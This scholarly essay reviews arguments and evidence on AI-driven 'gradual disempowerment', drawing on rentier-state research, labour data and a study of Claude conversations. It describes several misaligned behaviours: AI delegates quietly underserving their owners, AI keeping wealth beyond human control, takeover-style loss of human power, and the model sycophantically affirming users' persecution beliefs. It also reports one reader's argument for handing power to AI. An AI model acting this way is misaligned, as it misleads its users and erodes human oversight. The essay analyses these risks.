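Readers of the essay's LessWrong version disputed the history. Some pointed out that the heirs of the European nobility are still rich on average, and others that most noble families no longer live on rents from land. A more damaging objection was that well-aligned AI would be wholly devoted to its owners. If aristocrats had owned 90 per cent of the capital, and 90 per cent of manufacturers and workers had been just as devoted to making them richer, the manufacturer in the example would have handed over his 850 pounds. Millidge's comparison therefore holds only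 if AI keeps some of the wealth it produces. The aristocrats also lost their wealth to other people, but humanity as a whole would lose wealth only if it passed to something that no person controls.

### How long it would take

Suppose people effectively control 99 per cent of the world's capital, and the other 1 per cent grows 10 percentage points a year faster. The ratio of the smaller pool to the larger begins at 1 to 99. With continuous compounding, the two are equal after *t* years, where

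(1 ÷ 99) × e<sup>0.10*t*</sup> = 1, so *t* = ln(99) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 46 years.

If the gap is 1 percentage point, the answer is about 460 years, which is longer than any modern stock market has existed. A parent might reasonably worry about the earlier figure.

This calculation assumes that each pool grows only from its own returns. Millidge describes a leak of wealth from the human pool to the other one, which reduces people's share much faster. If both pools earn the same return but people's capital leaks away at a rate of 10 per cent a year, people's share after *t* years is 0.99 × e<sup>−0.10*t*</sup>, which falls to a half in about seven years.

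| Yearly loss to the human pool | Slower growth only | Leak into the other pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 46 years | 7 years |
| 1 per cent | 460 years | 68 years |

Nobody has measured either rate, so the table is not a forecast. It shows that people could lose control within a decade or keep it for centuries, depending on these rates, which the argument usually leaves vague. People also wouldn't lose everything once their share fell to half. Someone who owned a thousandth of today's economy would be extremely rich, and Millidge himself expects that most people might live far better than they do now while their share shrank towards zero.

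Davidson mentions two ways such a gap could open. In one, AI systems acquire the right to own property and keep what they earn. They could then reinvest nearly everything, while people spent part of their income on houses and holidays. But he sees no competitive pressure to grant this right, because an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still own the profits. People might grant it out of sympathy for AI systems, but lawmakers would have to do so openly. They could also tax the AI systems' gains. If AI-owned capital earned 20 per cent a year and human-owned capital earned 10 per cent, a 50 per cent tax would close the gap.

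Alternatively, AI delegates might fail the owners they are supposed to serve. Official records would still show people owning everything, and there would be no separate gains to tax. An investor whose AI manager earned 10 percentage points less than a neighbour's would presumably switch, so competition should expose the worst delegates. But if all delegates fell short by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal it. Davidson thinks the distinctive version requires this kind of partly misaligned AI.

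Millidge concedes that companies have little direct reason to build agents wholly independent of people. He expects such agents to come from mistakes, hostile people, or businesses slowly giving their systems more autonomy. He wants people to keep a monopoly on long-term planning, and thinks agents working on short, limited tasks would be relatively safe.

### Owners who need nobody

If Davidson is right, most people still have reason to worry about the few who own the capital. On this concern, Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those organisations' power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour removes the economic reason, much as oil revenue can free a government from depending on its citizens' work.

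A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers for their children. Drago and Laine grant that this demand may survive, but doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to fund schools, since educated citizens would no longer bring them a return. Companies would not need ordinary customers either. They could sell land, energy and computing power to one another and to governments, and their owners might spend the profits on security or on colonising Mars.

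These arguments suggest a warning sign that anyone can check, the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022 that share was 11.5 per cent in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. If it grew until governments relied on company taxes as heavily as oil exporters rely on oil revenue, they would have less reason to care whether citizens had work. The share is a more useful warning sign than wages, which could rise until shortly before they collapsed.

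Laine's earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argued that AI of this kind would entrench those who already hold power. Many readers thought he was mainly concerned with inequality between people, so he later added a note explaining that he also meant humanity's position as a whole and its ability to change society. His forecast seems to contradict Millidge's, in which established owners lose ground to newcomers. But newcomers in the Industrial Revolution could start with their own skill and a small loan. If AI did all the skilled work, a poor person would have little to start with, so any newcomers would probably be AI systems or people who were already rich.

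Davidson suggests a partial remedy. The government could tax AI once to give everyone some capital, and legally require them to invest it and spend only the interest. Everyone would have an income without depending on the treasury each year. A government that wanted the money back would have to confiscate property, which is harder than letting a benefit fall behind inflation. The remedy would still need courts that enforced the law against the government.

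### Being rich and being able to refuse

Richard Ngo, who in 2019 had questioned Christiano's scenario of sudden breakdown, wrote about this kind of dependence in March 2026. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (Ngo, 2026) defines autonomy roughly as not relying on others, so that a person or group could survive and pursue its plans even if others turned hostile. Ngo argues that economists tend to ask what is rational at the margin, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, a tyrant may execute very few people while his subjects denounce one another to prove their loyalty, so judging his power by the number of executions would greatly underestimate it.

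One of Ngo's examples is a tax on the value of land, which economists like because it doesn't reduce the supply of land. Suppose the family in Moravec's story owns its field, grows its own food and earns hardly any cash, so it owes almost no income tax. Then a robot company offers 10,000 dollars a year to put solar panels on the field, and the government taxes land at 80 per cent of its rental value. The family now owes 8,000 dollars a year. Because it has so little cash, it has to let the field to the company, although it never wanted to sell or let it.

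Commenters replied that supporters of the tax often want to share the proceeds equally. The family could put its share towards the tax and always afford land of average value, though perhaps not this field. It would be fed and housed, but its independence would depend on a government payment. Another reader objected that economists can explain threats and commitments by studying repeated games. That is a fair criticism of Ngo's account of economics, but it doesn't affect the example of the family.

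The essay helps explain why a generous dividend might not replace a wage, since a shareholder is safe only as long as nobody with power over her income turns against her. But its support for gradual disempowerment is limited. Ngo wrote about economic reasoning in general and left readers to work out most of his criticisms of economic thinking about AI. He also admitted that people who reason this way had correctly predicted how AI would spread and how much investors would spend on it. He suggested that economic reasoning may work best in the short term, while institutions are stable.

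### Whether people would put up with it

The other writers all ask what would happen to people's power if the economy changed, but Jedlička, in a paper from August 2026, asks why people would let it change so smoothly. Jedlička criticises the 2025 paper and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička does not claim that gradual disempowerment is impossible, but finds both accounts less plausible because they do not fully specify their social mechanisms and include no feedback that would counteract the changes.

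Yet people who feel threatened by a technology have repeatedly organised against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Workers displaced by AI may be better at organising than earlier workers, because many are skilled professionals. Others will depend on the AI industry for their living and defend it, so Jedlička expects conflict between the two groups.

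The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, and Jedlička doubts that all three would arrive at the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues call "global and permanent". Krueger would answer that countries that hold out become easy targets. That may be true of a small country, but it is less obviously true of the European Union.

Jedlička derives from this the idea of a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI begins to advance so fast that it transforms society. A social singularity is an upheaval that people cause because they expect such a point, and it may come first. If enough voters and governments act on that expectation, they may redirect or stop the technology, which would help to prevent the technological singularity.

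The criticism is right that the scenarios are too smooth, but its examples come from times when organisations still needed people. The screenwriters could bargain because studios needed scripts. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers, but it depended on those soldiers being willing to go. The 2025 paper concerns a time when organisations no longer need human workers or soldiers, and successful protests by people who were still needed cannot show what would happen then. The paper's description of the earlier years would be more convincing if it explained why people did not act while they could still strike. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, that a government may suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that decades of quiet drift may come before any upheaval.

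### Novelty and plausibility

Davidson disputes both the novelty and the plausibility of gradual disempowerment. He disputes its novelty by calling it a useful way of looking at misalignment and concentrated power, but not an important risk in its own right. He disputes its plausibility by estimating that it is ten times less likely than those dangers. Kulveit's king and Millidge's aristocrats are meant to show that owners and rulers could lose control, so they address only his estimate. Jedlička's complaint that opposition is missing also concerns plausibility, but the charge of technological determinism concerns novelty too, because it places the recent scenarios in the same tradition as Ellul.

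Davidson thinks the more likely outcome is the one older critics described. Arendt had described a ruler who needed no supporters, and Kaczynski's manifesto had described an elite that needed no workers. Drago and Laine explain more clearly why such an elite would stop paying for schools. The 2025 paper adds the claim that the elite would also lose control, which Davidson thinks is the least likely part. Defenders can therefore make the argument more plausible by dropping that claim, but this also makes it less new.

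### Whether it would be bad

In the comments on the LessWrong version of Millidge's essay, one reader agreed that humanity would probably lose its power but denied that this had to be bad. Parents do not regard it as a disaster that their children will one day run the world, and the reader argued that people might come to see a peaceful transfer of influence to sophisticated AI systems in the same way, if those systems deserve moral consideration. Individual aristocrats often gained from industry, and few people now wish the aristocracy had stopped it to protect its position. Bostrom had taken a similar view of conscious, happy machines in 2004.

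Others in the discussion were unconvinced. One asked whether the proposal was to surrender in advance to whoever took over, and if so, "can I have all your stuff?" People who learn to value whatever their successors value will approve of any successor, so their approval is no evidence that the outcome is good. Another thought the important question was whether AI systems would care about us, and our caring about them does nothing to ensure that.

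The comparison with children also depends on AI systems having experiences that matter, which nobody has established. If they have none, the transfer would leave the future to machines that cannot enjoy it.

Davidson defends a narrower version that avoids this difficulty. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to an aligned and more capable AI could be a grave mistake. A patient loses nothing worth keeping by letting a good surgeon operate, but the patient can usually choose another surgeon next time. Davidson's case is strongest where people can take decisions back from the AI. Otherwise, it relies entirely on their having judged the AI correctly the first time.

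Defenders of a peaceful transfer can point out that each of us is already far weaker than everyone else combined, yet laws still protect us. Those laws last partly because nearly everybody is weak alone and wants the same protection. AI systems that could easily cooperate with one another might not need laws that protect people.

Duvenaud expects arguments for the transfer to become part of the process. He told 80,000 Hours that the resources needed to keep one person alive might instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings, which could seem more sympathetic and morally better than we are. Keeping a "legacy human" alive would then begin to look irresponsible.

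## 1987 to 2026: evidence on whether institutions serve people they do not need

"Legacy humans" would have little to fear if governments kept serving people they did not need. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) argues that governments probably would not, because institutions serve people largely out of dependence on them. Political scientists have spent more than fifty years studying governments that needed far less of their citizens' money than others did.

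Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace rentier state theory to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with large payments from abroad could expand without taxing its citizens, and could afford to bribe some opponents and coerce others. Later writers reversed the American Revolution's slogan into "no representation without taxation". In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited *The Rentier State*, which established the term. Beblawi defines a rentier state as one whose income is paid by foreigners, goes directly to the government, and takes only a few people to produce. Saudi Arabia fits this definition, but a coffee exporter does not, because the money goes first to thousands of growers. Taxes on a domestic AI company would not come from foreigners, but hardly anybody would work to produce them, and that is the feature that matters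 for citizens' leverage over the government.

Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait relied on merchants for revenue and had to take account of their wishes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. In Crystal's account, the merchants did not become poor but gave up most of their political role in return for a share of the new wealth, an example of relative disempowerment. In Jordan, by contrast, a study by Laurie Brand found that people pressed harder for representation when foreign aid and money from Jordanians working abroad fell in the 1980s.

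John Waterbury, another specialist on the Middle East, found little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels had not demanded democracy.

### Oil and democracy across countries

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored their governments from 0 to 10, with 10 being the most democratic, and asked whether fuel exports as a share of national output predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD, and the country's earlier score. In his estimates, oil lowered the score of a state as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 by about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. A new field exporting 10 billion dollars of oil a year would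 lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head was 800 dollars, but by only 0.16 points if it was 8,000.

Exports of food and other crops did not do this damage. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the government little rent.

Oil frees a government from depending on its taxpayers, but it also pays for patronage and police, so a ruler might resist democracy because he is rich, whether or not he needs anybody. Ross tried to separate these explanations. When he added the share of revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent, which suggests that taxation explains part of it. Adding government consumption reduced the effect by 7 per cent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. But the influence of taxes faded within two or three years, while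 that of government spending lasted.

This gives little support to the claim about dependence, and the tax measure is poorly suited to the question about AI. It combines taxes on company profits with taxes on wages, so a government funded by taxes on a few automated companies would look the same as one funded by taxes on its citizens' wages.

A more serious difficulty is that countries differ in many ways besides oil. Comparing Saudi Arabia, which has oil and a king, with Portugal, which has neither, can mislead because kings and emirs ruled in Arabia before anyone drilled there. One remedy, called fixed effects, is to compare each country with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that oil lost its statistical significance when he did this.

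In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons with data going back as far as 1800, and found no tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. They also followed 53 resource-reliant states over time and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or shown no effect.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that analysing the long period as a whole had hidden a change. Before 1918, no country produced 100 dollars' worth of oil per person, in 2007 prices. For decades after that, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but at less than half the rate of other countries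 after 1980. This result held when Andersen and Ross compared countries with their own past.

They also objected to Haber and Menaldo's use of the 53 states. Most had become more democratic, but so had much of the world, and states without oil had moved further toward democracy. The gains in the 53 states could not show oil's effect without that comparison.

The timing is probably the best evidence in this literature for the claim about dependence. Countries pumped oil both before and after the 1970s, and the effect appeared only once governments received the money. But nationalisation gave rulers more to spend as well as less reason to tax, so we cannot tell from the timing which of the two mattered. And on average, the oil states still became more democratic after 1980, though more slowly than other countries.

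Other researchers dispute even this. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent studied 61 oil producers using several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect, including after 1980. Smith and Waldner think any political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Ross had earlier found that allowing for that region cut his estimate by about 60 per cent, though the remainder was still significant.

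Smith and Waldner add that the small Gulf monarchies are the ones that survived. The Kingdom of Hejaz, which had no oil industry, lost its independence to the future king of Saudi Arabia in 1925, so it never appears in modern data as an Arabian monarchy without oil. If oil helped small monarchies remain separate states, a researcher who looks only at existing states will find that oil and monarchy go together, even if oil never kept a monarch in power. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a curse and suggest that oil may have helped some new democracies last.

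Oil money has probably helped some authoritarian governments keep power since about 1980, but the evidence does not support a general law that governments stop answering to people whose taxes they do not need.

### Countries that already had the vote

Most readers of the 2025 paper worry that an existing democracy would decay, and the research on oil is more reassuring on this point. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, point out that the theory predicts only that autocracies will be slower to democratise, and need not imply any danger to democracies. Using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, they found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic. Caselli and Tesei, in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic, but had almost no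 effect on deeply entrenched autocracies and none on democracies.

Norway is the usual example. Norwegian men had the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, more than half a century before the large Ekofisk oil field was discovered in 1969. VoxEU attributes Norway's success largely to this order of events, because democrats are less likely than dictators to seize resources to strengthen their own position. The central bank manages the country's oil fund for the Ministry of Finance, which keeps politicians at some distance from the money. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy*, also credit good institutions, but add that offshore extraction was technically demanding and so rewarded productive work more than grabbing.

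Norway provides only limited evidence about whether institutions serve people they do not need. Its oil industry needed skilled people, and most of the government's revenue still comes from a working population that pays high taxes. Norwegian voters placed limits on their government while it needed them, which does not show that those limits would hold if it stopped needing them.

The treatment of pensioners comes closer to testing whether institutions serve people they do not need. Few pensioners work, none serve in the army, and many cost the treasury more than they pay in. Yet in most years since 2011, the British government has raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Retired people vote in large numbers, and the parties compete for their votes. Voting can evidently protect a group that employers and the army do not need.

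A defender of the 2025 paper could answer that pensioners have families who work, that workers expect to grow old, and that pensioners' votes count because human officials run the elections and human soldiers accept the results. This answer is reasonable, but it abandons the simple version of the claim. If pensioners are safe because other people are needed, a country could automate many jobs before its citizens lost their protection, provided people kept the jobs that this protection depends on.

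### Soldiers, taxpayers and schools

If dependence protects people, rulers who came to need more people should have given them more. Kulveit and colleagues think this happened. They cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. They also give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and became democracies about two generations later.

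In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to servicemen from the age of 19. The same law barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

There are also counterexamples. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the Deep South could not vote until 1965. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Prussia needed its labourers as conscripts and schooled their children, but until 1918 labourers had very little say in electing its parliament because it weighted votes by the tax each man paid. Voters fell into three classes that paid equal amounts of tax and chose equal numbers of electors. If one manufacturer paid 300 marks, ten shopkeepers 30 marks each and 300 labourers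 1 mark each, the manufacturer's vote counted for as much as those of all 300 labourers.

Statistical studies suggest that governments extended the vote at least as much because they feared revolt as because people were useful. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments tended to extend the vote when revolutions broke out in neighbouring countries. This is consistent with people having some leverage, because a crowd that may rebel has something to withhold. But as Arendt saw, that leverage depends on whether the police and the army will act against the crowd, and it is separate from the leverage workers have when employers need them.

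The findings on schooling are also mixed. Philippe Aghion and co-authors found that large investments in primary education tended to come when a country faced a military rival, which supports the claim that states educate people they need. Agustina Paglayan, whom the 2025 paper cites on this subject, found that central governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling to teach obedience after internal conflicts frightened them. A government with automated police might stop providing such schooling, but it is less clear that the children would lose a service designed for their benefit.

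The cleanest evidence comes from a property tax campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Jonathan Weigel studied the campaign, which sent collectors to a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. Compliance rose from almost nothing to about 12 per cent. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an assessment of the government, an increase of nearly a third. Because the selection was random, Waterbury's doubt does not apply, and taxation did make people ask more of the government. The experiment did not test whether the government met their demands.

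### What an oil state still needs

Mahdavy's own example, Iran, shows how much an oil state still depends on people. The Shah had enormous oil revenues and did not have to depend on taxpayers, but he still needed workers to pump the oil and soldiers to fire on crowds. In late 1978 oil workers went on strike and stopped the country's exports. The Shah had spent much of his revenue on the armed forces, but in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the monarchy fell.

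Oil states may therefore understate what would happen under AI. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their militaries, but found no sign that they had more military personnel relative to their labour force. A state with automated oil fields and robot soldiers would not have had to deal with the strike or the generals.

The Gulf states are also evidence against the theory, because they treat their citizens better than the foreign workers whose labour they need much more. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. They cannot vote, and for decades many could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Citizens receive free health care and education, and often a government job.

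Part of the explanation is that people's leverage depends on how easily they can be replaced. Qatar needs builders, but it can send any one of them home and hire another. Its rulers cannot so easily replace citizens, who supply political support and many of the officials. An AI system that could do an official's job would make citizens easier to replace. Until then, the comfort of Qatari citizens shows that people can lose economic importance and still live well, though Qataris have little formal power over their government.

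Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, apply the comparison with rentier states to public finance. They propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, with use measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A 10 per cent rate would raise 10 cents of tax on each dollar a customer spends. They want governments to pass such laws while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

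The tax could itself make a government more of a rentier. But the proposed tax applies only to final consumers, so revenue would at least depend on people having money to spend. That dependence would be weak if the money came from the government, which would then be taxing its own payments.

### Jobs at the end of 2026

The oil states show what may happen to people whom a government needs less. There is suggestive evidence from the United States that employers already need people less. In the third quarter of 2025, workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector was 53.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The figure of about 60 per cent in the 2025 paper covers the whole economy and uses a different method.) But most of the decline since 2000 came before 2015, when no language model could do office work.

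*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report on white-collar work by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its path from 2005 to 2019. Since April 2023 the number has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent lower than usual in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the broader economy.

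The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. The estimate also depends on the assumed growth trend. The shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of the expected number and built up over nearly seven years, so it would disappear if underlying growth since 2019 had been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year lower.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would be weak evidence about political influence. The missing workers can still vote, and 31.9 million others could stop work. Job counts do not measure how many of those 31.9 million an employer could do without, or how long it could manage if they left.

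Whether people resist job losses may depend more on how the jobs disappear than on how many do. A company that dismisses 500 people creates a group who know one another and whom to blame. If it hires 500 fewer graduates over five years, the people affected may never learn that the jobs would have existed. They have no colleagues to organise with and no employer to strike against. Jedlička expects displaced professionals to resist, but resistance would be harder for people who never entered the profession.

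Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, proposes that the government use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, and aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. According to Irwin and Brown, he reasons that a tight job market gives workers other offers and lets them demand better conditions, which fits the argument about leverage. The committee that wrote to President Johnson in 1964, by contrast, wanted to separate income from jobs. Sperling's plan would preserve some of workers' ability to refuse, but a worker whose job exists because the government chose to fund it has less bargaining power than one whose employer would lose money without her.

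### Conversations with Claude

In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, including Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas from the 2025 paper, published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used AI models to look for exchanges that might lead a user to believe something false about the world, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards.

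Severe cases were rare: about one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to distort the user's view of reality, about one in 2,100 their value judgements, and about one in 6,000 their actions. Claude enthusiastically agreed with some users that other people were persecuting them. Other users had Claude write whole messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them unchanged. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and they rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others.

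That preference supports Christiano's worry about measurable goals, since a company that trained its models on user ratings could make the problem worse. It also lends some support to the claim that people may welcome changes that weaken their judgement. But the study measures effects on individual users, not their leverage over institutions. A nurse who lets Claude write every message to her sister has handed over part of her private life, but she can still close a ward by going on strike. She would lose that power once the hospital could run without nurses, even if she had never used a chatbot.

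The two could eventually overlap. If enough nurses asked the same system whether to strike, and it reliably talked them out of it, they would have leverage they never used. The study did not examine this.

### What would count for or against the argument

The 2025 paper predicts that people can lose influence while staying well off, so a useful test has to hold income fixed. Suppose AI replaces most accountants in one country and the government pays them their old salaries for life. The argument gains support if, after some years, governments respond less to their votes and protests than to those of similar people who still work, and loses support if the former accountants remain as influential as pensioners.

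Ireland is a partial test of what happens when a democracy relies on a few companies. In 2023 corporation tax supplied more than a quarter of its tax revenue, and ten corporate groups paid about half of that. Irish voters still change their governments and public services have not collapsed, which counts mildly against the argument. But the Irish government spent years in court arguing that Apple did not owe it about 13 billion euros in back taxes, and in 2024 it lost and had to collect the money. These companies employ many people in Ireland, so the government had more than one reason to please them.

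The strongest evidence against the argument would be a country that drew most of its revenue from automated companies and had largely automated its police and army, but whose voters could still dismiss the government and impose costs on those companies. The strongest evidence against its critics would be an established democracy that stopped responding to its voters as it automated these functions, without a coup or a fall in living standards. Neither kind of country exists yet.

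Delayed effects make both tests harder to interpret. If democracy in South Korea and Taiwan took two generations to follow mass education, it might take as long to decay after governments stopped needing educated people, so ten years of good government would prove little. Defenders of the argument would therefore have to say in advance how long a delay they expect. Otherwise, no amount of continued good government could count as evidence against the argument.
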